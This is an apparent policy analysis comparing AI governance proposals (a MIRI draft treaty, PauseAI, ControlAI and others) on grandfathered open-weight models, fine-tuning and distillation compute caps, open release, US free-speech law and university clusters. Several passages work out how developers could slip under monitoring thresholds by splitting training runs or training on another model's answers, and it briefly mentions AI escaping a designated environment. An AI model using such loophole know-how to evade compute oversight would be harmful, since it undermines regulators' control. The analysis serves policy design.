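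Old models can also become more capable without any change to their weights. Scher and colleagues want the agency to watch for new ways of writing prompts that make an old model perform much better. They also point to models that give better answers when they use more computing power on each question, a trend they trace to OpenAI's o-series. A test on the start date would therefore underestimate what people might get from the same model a few years later. The draft lets the agency require tests only of models from declared training runs, which excludes old ones. The agency could download and test an old open model itself, but the draft gives it no power to withdraw the model if the results were alarming.

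### Could governments recall a dangerous model?

One objection to grandfathering is that it protects the models a government would most want to remove. Suppose testers discovered, a year after the treaty began, that an exempted open model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents wouldn't prevent this, because someone seeking instructions needs only a few answers. The treaty would bar developers from using more than 10^24 FLOP to train a new model with the same ability, but anyone could still download the old one.

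Scher and colleagues argue that a ban on using open models that are already released wouldn't work. People who meant no harm would probably obey a recall, so a hospital would lose its AI assistant while someone planning a poisoning kept a copy of the model. Scher and colleagues also doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and call such monitoring "certainly not morally desirable".

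This answer is convincing for keeping a copy and running it in private. It is much weaker for hosting and selling access, which depend on businesses that governments can identify and fine. If Hugging Face and the large cloud companies had to drop a model, many newcomers would give up, because they would have to find an unofficial source, download hundreds of gigabytes and, for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, get nine or more H100s.

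PauseAI suggests a similar approach for dangerous algorithms. It would ban their publication using the methods governments use against illegal pornography. Those laws haven't eliminated such material, but they have kept it off mainstream websites. PauseAI doesn't extend the comparison to weights, and the MIRI notes don't discuss removing models from hosting sites, though governments could ban hosting even if, as the notes say, they can't control private use.

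Researchers use open models to study how AI systems fail, and takedowns would cut off their easy access to the models that most need study. Takedowns would work best against the largest models, which few people can store or run, but monitoring chips already offers some control over those. A dangerous model small enough for a laptop would be easy to pass on and could run almost anywhere, so neither takedowns nor chip monitoring would do much to contain it.

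## How far could people modify an existing open model?

The MIRI draft would let anyone make small changes to an old open model, and would ban very large ones. PauseAI and ControlAI propose no separate limit for modifications, so fine-tuning would fall under their general training rules, if those cover it at all.

### The limits on further training

Scher and colleagues count any training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training, whatever its purpose. The same rule would cover a hospital that fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3 on discharge letters and a company that gives the model a second huge training run. The limits apply only to the FLOP in the new run, not to those used to train the original model.

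People could further train an existing model without telling anyone if they used less than 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, they would need the same approval as for a new model and could use only listed techniques. Above 10^23 FLOP, the run would be illegal. The cap on training new models is ten times higher, but those models start from scratch. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, so one further training run at the 10^23 cap would add 0.25% to that.

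Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could run unmonitored, would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers and achieves half of that in practice. At the same rate, someone could secretly exceed the post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP after about 73 days and reach 10^24 in two years.

Ordinary fine-tuning needs far less compute. If the hospital trained a 14-billion-parameter model once on 100,000 letters of about 1,000 tokens each, it would use about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, assuming six FLOP per parameter per token. That is less than a thousandth of the amount that requires approval, and a single H100 would finish in under two and a half hours. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on the same letters would take at most 4 × 10^20 FLOP. This upper bound counts all 671 billion parameters for every token, though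 the model uses only some of them.

For the largest models, memory could be a tighter limit than FLOP. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) extends the institute's definition of a monitored cluster to any with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. At two bytes per weight, a common format for training, DeepSeek-V3's weights alone take up about 1,340 gigabytes. Retraining all of them in that format would therefore require a monitored cluster, however short the run. Smaller developers could avoid this by compressing the original weights and training only a small add-on.

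### Do several runs add up?

The draft bans any single post-training run above the limit, but none of its articles counts successive runs on the same model together. Read literally, it would let a developer train an old model with just under 10^22 FLOP, save the result and train it further the following week, without reporting any of the runs to the agency. In a year, 16 H100s could perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP this way, five times the limit for a single run. People could also take turns with an open model, each publishing a modified version for the next person to train further.

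Other passages in the draft support a stricter reading. The notes describe the thresholds as limits on the total operations used to train an AI. The definition of a training run includes training in planned stages, so an inspector could argue that fifty weekly runs were one run with pauses. The draft also restricts research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds, although splitting a run in two takes little or no research. It explicitly bars owners from breaking up a cluster or rotating chips between sites to escape monitoring, but the article on training has no equivalent rule.

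The European Union's AI Act refers to the "cumulative compute" used to train a model, which suggests adding up the compute from its training stages. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubted that the phrase would cover newer sources of ability unless regulators interpreted it quite broadly.

If the limit applied to the total of all training runs on a model, people could break it unknowingly, because a downloaded model comes with no reliable record of the training it has had since the treaty began. A hospital, for example, might exceed the limit with a two-hour fine-tune. Negotiators could instead add up only the runs of one developer, or of developers working together. That would stop a company from evading the limit by splitting its training into weekly pieces, but unrelated developers could still build on one another's published models.

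### How much could 10^23 FLOP add?

The best evidence on what post-training can do comes from reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. Developers usually make them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts difficult problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI estimated the compute used in this stage for three open models. The table compares those estimates with the hospital's fine-tune.

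| Modification | Estimated FLOP | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital fine-tunes a 14-billion-parameter model | 8 × 10^18 | Free |
| Reinforcement learning for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | 4 × 10^19 | Free |
| Reinforcement learning for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 1 to 1.5 × 10^23 | At or above the cap |
| Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10^23 | Banned |

DeepSeek made R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further with reinforcement learning, which took about a fifth as much compute as V3's initial training. That was still six times the treaty's cap, so nobody could legally repeat it in one run. Nvidia's run is too close to the cap to tell whether it would be legal, because the compute estimate depends on how efficiently the chips worked. Nvidia reported using 140,000 H100-hours, which would occupy 16 H100s for a year. The 73 days calculated from MIRI's assumptions may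 therefore be too short for this kind of training.

These estimates leave out the fine-tuning on worked solutions that came before reinforcement learning in the Nvidia and Microsoft models. If the agency counted both stages as one run, Nvidia's total would be higher. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that counting FLOP still involves technical ambiguities.

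Phi-4-reasoning scored impressively on tests after very little reinforcement learning, so a cap on compute can fail to prevent large improvements. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that raising spending on reinforcement learning from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. At the cloud prices Epoch AI used, 10^23 FLOP would cost about $200,000, within the range Amodei described.

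Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more compute an ordinary model would have needed in its initial training to match its reasoning version. Epoch's researchers based the estimates on a curve they fitted relating that compute to test scores. On several maths and science tests, the ordinary model would have needed around ten times as much, although the reasoning versions had probably used less than 20 per cent more training compute. For Anthropic's models, the estimates ranged from no gain to a hundredfold gain.

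These figures are hard to apply to the treaty because the researchers had little data and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and because the gains were uneven. Nearly all the tests showed some improvement, but about a tenth showed essentially none, and creative writing benefited much less than maths. Reasoning training works best where a computer can check the answer, so an old model might improve considerably at programming but hardly at all at drafting letters.

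How much an old model could still gain from more reinforcement learning would depend on how much it had already had. Results published by OpenAI and DeepSeek suggest that each tenfold increase brings a roughly similar improvement. If so, another 10^23 FLOP would give DeepSeek-R1, which has already had 6 × 10^23, only about a fifteenth of the improvement from a tenfold increase. Phi-4-reasoning could receive about 2,500 times its original amount within the cap, which is more than three tenfold increases. But its developers might run out of suitable problems, or the small model might stop improving, long before then.

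The cap would therefore limit the strongest reasoning models most, while leaving weaker ones room to catch up. This fits poorly with MIRI's recommendation to keep AI abilities below the current frontier as a precaution, since people could start with a frontier model and improve it. MIRI explains its limits for new training but gives no calculation for the 10^23 figure, and it says the effect of post-training compute on ability is very uncertain.

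### Training a new model on an old one's answers

A developer can also transfer abilities from one model to another by distillation, which means training the second model on the first one's outputs. The method is already common. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra partly on data generated by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used answers from OpenAI's o3-mini to train Phi-4-reasoning. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on outputs from an early version of R1. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* suggests that the ordinary version of xAI's Grok-3 was also trained on reasoning models' outputs, because it did well on a maths test.

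The MIRI draft has no rule against distillation, but training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use it only if the agency put it on the approved list. Below that limit, a developer could train a new small model on as many of an old model's answers as the limit allowed, which is about 120 billion tokens for a 14-billion-parameter model. Producing the answers is inference, so it apparently wouldn't count towards the limit.

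The loophole weakens the case for 10^22 FLOP as a safe level. Scher and colleagues chose it partly because models of that size had seemed harmless so far, but many of those models were trained on ordinary text. A stock of worked answers from the best old models could be much better training material. MIRI says its thresholds are a gamble on the algorithms and data quality that exist when the treaty starts, and that the treaty would limit improvements in data only to some extent.

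On the other hand, distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, would not normally produce a model much more capable than the original. It would mostly transfer existing abilities to smaller models. That could still be dangerous if the original could help someone build a weapon, because small models are the hardest to contain.

The other plans could be stricter. PauseAI's ban would apply to a distilled general model of any size if people expected it to outperform GPT-4. ControlAI's ban on AI systems improving or developing other AI systems might rule out all distillation, depending on how the regulator interpreted it.

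### Improving a model without training it

Better prompts and longer thinking can improve an old model's answers without changing its weights, so neither would count towards the limits in the MIRI draft.

About half of the gain that Epoch AI measured in Anthropic's reasoning model came from letting the model think for longer, and the other half from training. The longer thinking produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens. But the owner of an old open model controls how long it runs, and could let it think that long on an important question.

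Longer thinking could also make up for reinforcement learning that the treaty forbids. According to *How well does RL scale*, an analysis of published results, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold improves a model about as much as tripling the computing power it uses per answer. If that held for old models, a developer limited to a tenth of the planned reinforcement learning could recover the loss by tripling the computing power per answer. The analysis also cites estimates that a thousandfold increase in computing power per answer is worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power for training. Few people could afford the thousandfold increase for every question, but a government or a criminal group might need only a few answers.

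PauseAI suggests considering limits on publishing better ways to run models, which it calls "runtime improvements", because running a model differently can improve its performance. It gives no example of an improvement it would restrict and doesn't say who would decide.

A ban on publishing new methods could slow their spread, but existing methods are already public. For example, anyone can ask a reasoning model to spend longer on a problem. Companies could also still use their own discoveries privately, unless governments banned the research as well. A publication ban would be particularly hard to apply to prompting, because users find useful prompts by experimenting and share them in conversation. A new algorithm that made models run ten times faster would be easier to recognise and restrict.

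The MIRI draft treats these techniques differently. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting, but its notes say that the wider research ban would need to cover advances in inference algorithms. Finding a better prompt would therefore probably be legal, but developing a much more efficient way to run a model might not be.

### Fine-tuning under the PauseAI and ControlAI plans

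PauseAI doesn't say whether its approval rule for training runs covers fine-tuning. If it does, the hospital would need permission from an international agency to train its 14-billion-parameter model for two and a half hours. The model is well above the example threshold of 1 billion parameters, which applies regardless of how little training is planned.

PauseAI's ban could reach even further. It covers the training of general systems expected to exceed GPT-4, and some open models already do. If fine-tuning counts as training, nobody could fine-tune one of these models, even for a hospital, unless someone could guarantee the result was safe. If the ban covers only a model's initial training, people could improve existing models without limit. The text supports either reading, and PauseAI has no intermediate rule like the MIRI draft's 10^23 FLOP threshold.

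ControlAI's application licence covers modifications, but only to "approved" models. If a company published a new model under a training licence, a hospital that fine-tuned it would apparently need an application licence, though approval for such a small change might be automatic. The rule doesn't clearly cover open models released before the law, which would have no approval.

ControlAI's training licence might apply instead, depending on whether the regulator counted the compute used to train the original model. Llama 3.1 405B took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so anyone who fine-tuned it, even for an hour, would need a licence if that compute counted. Hardly anybody would need one if only the new run counted. A data centre with just under 100 H100s would need no compute licence, and at the speeds in MIRI's calculation it could perform 10^23 FLOP in about 12 days and match the compute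 used for DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning in about 70 days. ControlAI's general prohibitions, including its demand for a safety case, would be the main restraint on such a run.

Legislation could set a separate rule for modified models. For example, California's vetoed AI safety bill, SB 1047, had its own compute threshold for fine-tuning.

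## Could new models below the limits be released openly?

None of the three plans has an explicit rule on publishing the weights of a new model. Under the MIRI draft, a developer could probably publish any model it trained legally. Under the PauseAI and ControlAI plans, the developer might need an agency's approval or a safety case, depending on how officials interpret vague wording.

A plan can allow developers to train a model but prohibit them from publishing its weights. In its 2024 *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, asked governments to prohibit the open release of models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. Developers could still have trained such models under rules for high-risk AI. Meta, for example, could have trained Llama 3.1 405B, which is over that limit, and sold access to it, but could not have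 published its weights.

### Is publishing weights a deployment?

PauseAI would require an agency to test and approve deployments. This rule has no minimum model size, and the policy page doesn't define deployment or mention weights. The effect on new open models therefore depends on whether publishing weights online counts as deployment.

On a narrow reading, uploading a model's weights to Hugging Face isn't deployment, because the developer doesn't put the model into service the way a company does when it launches a chatbot. The people who downloaded the model and put it to use would then need the approval. The agency could receive thousands of applications for one model, and many hobbyists would probably never apply.

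A broad reading fits the rule's purpose better. If uploading didn't count, a company that needed approval to sell access to a model could avoid the tests by giving the model away. The agency would also lose its only chance to stop a dangerous open model, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards. But the broad reading would cover every new open model, however small. PauseAI's example threshold for training is 1 billion parameters, so a student could train a model with 500 million parameters without asking anyone but would need an international agency's permission to share it.

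The test would also be harder for open models to pass. The operator of a closed model can block dangerous requests, whereas users of an open model can remove its safeguards. PauseAI asks whether a model has a dangerous capability, so training it to refuse wouldn't be enough. Testers would have to fine-tune the model as an attacker might, then check what it could do. They could still miss abilities that someone later brought out with better methods. PauseAI accepts that testing alone isn't sufficient, but doesn't list any other technical condition for deployment.

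PauseAI's liability rule could discourage developers from releasing a model openly even after it is approved. A company that sells access can close a criminal's account, but a laboratory can't do this once it has published the model's weights, so a small laboratory might keep an approved model private.

### What PauseAI's capability test leaves

PauseAI's compute and parameter tests seem to allow many new open models. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would pass both, and so would OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

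The capability test removes most of that room. Özcan and colleagues report that in July 2025 an updated R1 was ahead of Anthropic's closed model Opus 4, which came out more than two years after GPT-4, on benchmarks that combine several tests. This compares R1 with GPT-4 only indirectly, but a developer planning another R1 would have little reason to expect it to do worse than GPT-4. The ban would therefore apply to such a run, even though it used less than half the permitted FLOP.

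The room for open releases would also shrink every year. If the compute needed to match a given model keeps falling threefold a year, matching a 10^25 FLOP model from 2023 would take about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP in 2029 and 5 × 10^21 in 2030. By 2030, PauseAI's ban would cover general models trained with too little compute for the MIRI draft to require a developer to report them.

How many small models the ban would cover depends largely on what it means to exceed GPT-4. A small model can be better than GPT-4 at mathematics and still know far fewer facts. The ban would cover many small models if beating GPT-4 at one important task were enough, and fewer if average scores were compared. PauseAI doesn't specify which comparison it would use.

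On either reading, a developer could publish a new general model only if it was roughly as good as GPT-4 or worse. People would keep the better open models they already had, so few would want the new one for general use. It might still be worth making for a language that older models handle badly, or for a phone with little memory. The ban would not cover narrow systems, though they might need approval for deployment.

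### What the MIRI draft leaves to the owner

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no article on releasing the models it lets people train. It sets no conditions on what developers do with models trained with less than 10^22 FLOP, so someone could train one and post it immediately without telling the agency.

The agency can test a model trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but the stated purpose is to show whether the treaty's limits need changing. Other governments get no access to the model unless its owner grants it. Because the draft leaves that decision to the owner, the owner can presumably grant access to everybody.

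Suppose the tests showed that a finished model, trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, could help someone design a pathogen. Nothing in the draft treaty would stop the owner from uploading the weights. It would be too late for the agency to pause training, and the Director-General's 30-day emergency power doesn't cover release. The Director-General could warn the public if that might reduce the chance of human extinction. The United States and China could agree to amend the treaty, and a national government could use its own laws to block the release.

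Inspectors might be able to prevent open release informally. The draft doesn't limit the grounds on which American or Chinese inspectors may refuse a run, so an inspector could withhold approval until the developer promised to keep the model closed. Developers would then face a release rule that isn't in the treaty and could differ from one run to the next.

The article on research could also prohibit some releases, because it forbids publishing banned research and nobody can run a model without knowing its design. A developer that released the weights of a model with a new and unusually efficient design would have to disclose the design, and would break the treaty if the agency had classed that design as banned. This would mostly affect models trained with less than 10^22 FLOP, since larger runs may use only approved techniques.

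Other parts of the draft mention deployment without regulating it. The notes describe the agency as "maintaining and clarifying limits on AI research, development, and deployment", but the articles set no limits on deploying permitted models. In the second of the stages that might lead up to the treaty, the United States and China would notify each other of deployments above agreed thresholds. Publishing a large model might count as a deployment, but the final text does not require notification. The appendix on immediate steps suggests that an American agency assess how open-source models affect national security. Scher and colleagues also want to negotiate standards for open weights with China.

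The gap would matter little at first. Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous with current algorithms, and people could already download stronger models released before the treaty. The gap would matter more if that estimate was wrong. A French company could publish a model trained under inspection, and people in countries outside the treaty could download it and train it further without inspection.

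### ControlAI's licences and safety cases

ControlAI's briefs have no rule for a developer that wants to publish a licensed model, but other parts of the plan, read strictly, could prevent open release above 10^25 FLOP. Applicants for a training licence must plan for shutting a dangerous model down, which they couldn't do to copies on other people's computers. The regulator would also struggle to enforce application licences on a published model, because people could build on it without contacting anyone.

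Below 10^25 FLOP, the main obstacle to open release would be ControlAI's demand for a safety case. The operator of a closed model could base its case partly on filters and monitoring. The developer of an open model would have to argue that the model wouldn't use dangerous capabilities even after strangers had modified it. That argument might take only a page for a model that just corrects spelling, but it might be impossible to make for a capable general model.

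The rule against AI escaping its designated environment raises a similar problem, because a published model has no designated environment and each user decides where to run it. A regulator could refuse open release altogether for that reason, or could apply the rule separately to each user's installation. The brief would also let the regulator settle the question directly by setting safety standards for deployment.

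### Plans that set rules for open release

The Centre for Future Generations justified its proposed ban by arguing that training a frontier model is expensive and takes great expertise, but once the weights are public, someone can cheaply use them for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. It expected the ban to spare most innovation and science that depends on open models, because those models usually take less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

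Their threshold could rise if models at that scale turned out to be safe, according to an introductory note, but under the main text it would fall periodically as algorithms and hardware improved. To keep pace with a threefold yearly improvement, governments would have had to lower the limit to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, a year after the summit. DeepSeek could not then have published a new model on the scale of R1, though it could have if the limit had stayed at 10^25.

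Two of the same researchers later helped write the report by Özcan and colleagues, which ties release to evidence of safety instead of a FLOP limit. Under its proposal, most models could stay open. If a frontier model exceeded the safety thresholds but was valuable to science, only vetted researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank controls access to its medical data. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't expose the weights. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to lead the work on the thresholds. They accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

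They propose common standards because developers now decide for themselves. Anthropic warned that Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published R1, which had higher general scores and few constraints. General scores don't measure the weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous than those scores suggest. OpenAI delayed its first open model since 2019 over safety concerns, but it did so voluntarily and under its own rules.

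Restricted downloads are vulnerable because a single leaked copy would make the model open. Özcan and colleagues hope that technical safeguards will eventually allow safer releases. Researchers are trying to build models whose safeguards survive fine-tuning, to encrypt weights so that only authorised users can change them, and to erase dangerous knowledge from trained models. This work is all at an early stage. If it succeeded, a regulator could approve more capable open models than it could today.

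In *AI Regulation*, an undated blueprint for national rules, Shahar Avin proposes that high-risk models normally be released openly after a period of commercial use. Developers would need permission to train these models, and would then offer them through controlled access for "some years" before the open release. Avin takes the idea from drug patents, after which other companies can make generic copies. A competition authority and a risk regulator would agree on the length of the period. The blueprint doesn't apply to low-risk models.

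An auditor would then judge whether the model was dangerous under the conditions of the time. If not, the developer or someone else would release it openly. If so, a national body or an international consortium would take it over and run it. The delay would give regulators years of evidence about how people misuse the model. It would also reduce the harm from a mistaken release, because after three years of threefold annual efficiency gains, other developers could match the model with a twenty-seventh of the compute.

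| Plan | Rule on publishing new weights | A small, low-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | None, unless publication counts as deployment | Might need approval |
| Scher and colleagues | None | Free to publish if trained legally |
| ControlAI | None, but a safety case may apply | Might need a safety case |
| Centre for Future Generations (2024) | Ban from 10^25 FLOP | Free to publish |
| Özcan and colleagues | Tiers based on evidence of safety | Probably open after a risk assessment |
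| Avin | Open after some years, if an audit finds no danger | Outside the blueprint |

### How better methods weaken the exemption

A fixed FLOP limit allows more capable models each year. If the FLOP needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^23 in two years. The table continues the calculation for five years. Its training times are for an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s at the speed MIRI assumes.

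| Years from now | FLOP for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s | Under the MIRI draft's current limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | At the cap |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | Needs approval |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | Needs approval |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | Needs approval |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | Needs approval |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days | Free |

After a little over four years, anyone with 16 H100s could train the equivalent of today's largest permitted model in about a week, without reporting it, and then publish it. Scher and colleagues give this steady progress as one reason to restrict research on algorithms. They also worry about sudden jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Officials could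 anticipate gradual progress and adjust the limits, but they might have little warning of a jump.

Developers could therefore keep training and publishing small models freely only if there were a ban on research that would make such models powerful. Without the ban, the agency would have to keep lowering its limits. If it cut the 10^22 limit threefold each year, the limit would be 1.1 × 10^21 after two years, which 16 H100s could reach in less than a day. Many developers would then need permission for the first time.

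Open release could speed up AI development. People who have a model's weights can study them, change them and use the model to produce training data for another. Someone who wanted to slow AI down would see this as a drawback of openness, but others see it as one of the main benefits.

### The case for openness

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023) opposed licensing the development of AI models. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. In his view, a government that insisted on such a guarantee would have to keep the full model from the public and allow access only through a restricted service. The few people with the full model would then be far more powerful than everyone else.

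Howard expected this imbalance to be unstable. Companies and governments would train their own models, which he thought would cost about $100 million, and others would steal weights through bribery or blackmail. Volunteers could also pool their gaming computers to train a model over the internet, so a government enforcing a compute limit would have to monitor personal computers. He concluded that licensing would concentrate power without keeping the technology from dangerous people.

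He proposed regulating use instead. Someone who misused a model would be liable, but its developer would not, which is the opposite of PauseAI's rule. Companies would disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, and governments would secure whatever would let an attacker do the most damage, such as machines that print DNA. With open models, many more experts could look for threats and build defences, as they already do with open-source software.

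Howard's argument about power applies most strongly to plans that let companies train a model but forbid them to publish it. The 2024 proposal by the Centre for Future Generations would do this, and ControlAI's training licence might. The argument applies less to the MIRI draft, which would stop every company from training new models above the cap and let them publish models below it. Scher and colleagues also worry about concentrated power, and think that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. But they would prevent anyone from building the most powerful models, whereas Howard would share them.

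The disagreement is mainly about whether defenders can keep up. Scher and colleagues expect some technologies to favour the attacker, possibly including biological weapons. Even in areas where defence might eventually win, such as computer security, they expect a period when AI can carry out attacks before anyone has secured all the important systems. Publishing a model gives attackers and defenders the same tool at the same time, but a hospital may take years to replace old software. Howard also argued that a model can't cause harm until someone uses it. That is true of a file on a disk, but it offers little reassurance if the danger is a system that pursues its own goals once someone runs it.

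Events since 2023 partly support both positions. Open models have become much more capable without a known catastrophe. But Özcan and colleagues, writing two years after Howard, were more cautious because they expected future models to give ordinary users real help with pathogens and cyberattacks. Their demand for evidence of safety might be a small burden for developers of small models if the tests were inexpensive and quick.

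### Would US courts allow controls on release?

PauseAI wants the United States, or California alone, to act without waiting for a treaty, so American courts might be the first to judge such rules. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block publication instead of punishing it afterwards.

It isn't clear that publishing weights is speech. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They discuss a 1990s case in which the programmer who wrote Snuffle, an encryption program, challenged a rule that required a licence to export it. A district court agreed that software could be speech. By Mark and Scher's account, the appeal court did not extend this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, because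 object code instructs machines and doesn't communicate with people. The same reasoning could leave weights unprotected.

The precedent is weak, as Mark and Scher acknowledge. The case never reached the Supreme Court, and courts have since considered how far software is functional rather than expressive. Researchers also study weights directly to learn how models work, so a lawyer could argue that publishing them communicates something to people.

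Even if courts protected weights as speech, Mark and Scher think the government could probably require approval before open release. They call this an administrative prior restraint and compare it to the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. Congress would have to pass a new law, and the approving agency's procedures might be too slow for AI. Courts have generally wanted licensing schemes that affect speech to have clear criteria, prompt decisions and a quick route to a judge. PauseAI's approval rule sets no deadline for decisions and lets the list of dangerous capabilities change over time, so it would need more detail to survive a court challenge.

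Restrictions on research would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher regard secrecy orders for AI research as a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The law is uncertain even for information about nuclear weapons. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. PauseAI's comparison with illegal pornography wouldn't help to defend the restrictions, because the First Amendment probably protects algorithms, unlike such pornography.

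The MIRI draft, which Scher also co-wrote, doesn't restrict the release of weights, though Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow such a restriction. It relies on a ban on publishing research, which courts would presume to be unconstitutional. A treaty wouldn't solve this problem, because the Constitution limits treaties too. If a court struck down the ban, the United States would have to lower the FLOP limits faster or require approval before developers published even small models.

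## Are universities, hobbyists and small companies exempt?

None of the three plans exempts universities, hobbyists or small companies by name. These groups are unrestricted only as long as their chips, models or training runs stay under a limit, and the limits differ widely.

A government can spare small actors by size or by status. Under a size rule, a university and a chatbot company with identical computing clusters have the same duties. A status rule names the kinds of organisation it covers or leaves out, as New York does when it exempts universities from its law on frontier AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a status rule under which statutes would cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses, so a university would need no exemption.

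A rule that exempts developers by status, such as being a university, is easier to follow because a student doesn't have to count FLOP to know whether the law applies. But these plans are motivated by the fear that a model could escape human control, and if it can, it makes little difference that a university trained it. A company could also pay a university to do training that the company isn't allowed to do. Rules based on the amount of training compute avoid this problem, but hardware improves, so a limit that only rich companies reach today may apply to an ordinary university department in a few years.

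### What universities own

Stanford University had 300 GPUs (graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip) in late 2024, while Microsoft was due to have 1.8 million, according to Kantrowitz (2024), in *Universities Are Woefully Under-Resourced For AI Research. They’re Fighting To Change That*. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said in Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) that even the best-resourced universities typically have only a few hundred advanced GPUs. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI*, estimate that companies have more than a thousand times as much compute as universities. Wald co-wrote that paper and has called for government support, so he has a reason to stress the gap, but even half that gap would be more than 500-fold.

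The MIRI draft limits unmonitored chips to 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's summary compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, but a university that pools its labs' equipment may have far more. The table uses the training speed that Scher and colleagues assume, and its last row treats every chip in Stanford's total as an H100.

| H100s in one cluster | Cost at 2025 prices | Time to 10^22 FLOP (approval needed above this) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (cap) | Under the MIRI draft | ControlAI's compute licence |
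|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 7 days | 2 years | Can stay on campus, unmonitored | Not needed |
| 64 | $2 million | 2 days | 6 months | Monitored site | Probably not needed |
| 300 | $9 million | 9 hours | 39 days | Monitored site | Needed |

Some of Stanford's chips may have been older. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, is rated at roughly a third of the H100's speed, so 300 A100s would equal about 95 H100s. That is still six times MIRI's limit but just under ControlAI's.

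### A university with 64 chips under the MIRI draft

The draft covers any set of AI chips above the limit if the chips are in the same place, have fast links between machines or work on jobs together. One of its examples is three eight-chip servers in the same building. The purpose of the cluster doesn't matter, so the rule would apply to a university cluster of eight servers with eight H100s each, even if climate scientists had bought it for simulations. Ownership may not matter either. If a linguistics lab and a physics lab each kept two eight-chip servers in the same basement, their 32 chips could count as one cluster, although each lab was within the limit.

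The university would have to report the cluster to its own government, which would list it in the register due within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. The entry would give the location, type and number of the chips and the connections between them. Scher and colleagues expect governments to trace chips through sales records, and they say that data on academic purchases will be readily available, so the servers would be difficult to hide. Their appendix on finding chips allows more time than the treaty's text. Officials would look for the largest clusters first and spend up to two years tracking down those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents.

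The servers would then probably have to leave the campus, since the appendix requires clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents to move. The agency would need 14 days' notice and would have to approve the transfer. The university's researchers would use the chips remotely, which Scher and colleagues do not consider too burdensome. They suggest that governments could buy chips or attract owners with subsidised electricity, but the draft doesn't specify who would pay for hosting.

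Remote access could restrict the university more than they suggest. If the agency required slow connections between the chips, researchers could hardly train anything on them, even below 10^22 FLOP, where the draft requires no approval. A researcher might then find it easier to train a small model on two servers in a campus basement than on all eight at the monitored site. The university couldn't keep two servers and send away the other six, because the draft forbids splitting up a cluster to evade the rule.

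If the chips kept their fast connections, they would pass 10^22 FLOP in under two days. A doctoral student planning a weekend training run could therefore need approval from the American and Chinese inspectors, and the draft sets no deadline for them to answer. Further training of an existing open model would become illegal after about 18 days, when the training reached 10^23 FLOP.

Even very small runs might need approval if a student did many of them. The draft's definition of a training run includes large-scale hyperparameter searches, in which researchers train a model many times with different settings to find the best ones. A hundred versions at 2 × 10^20 FLOP each would total 2 × 10^22 FLOP, twice the approval threshold, although each version alone would use a fiftieth of the threshold amount. The draft doesn't define "large-scale".

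### Research topics

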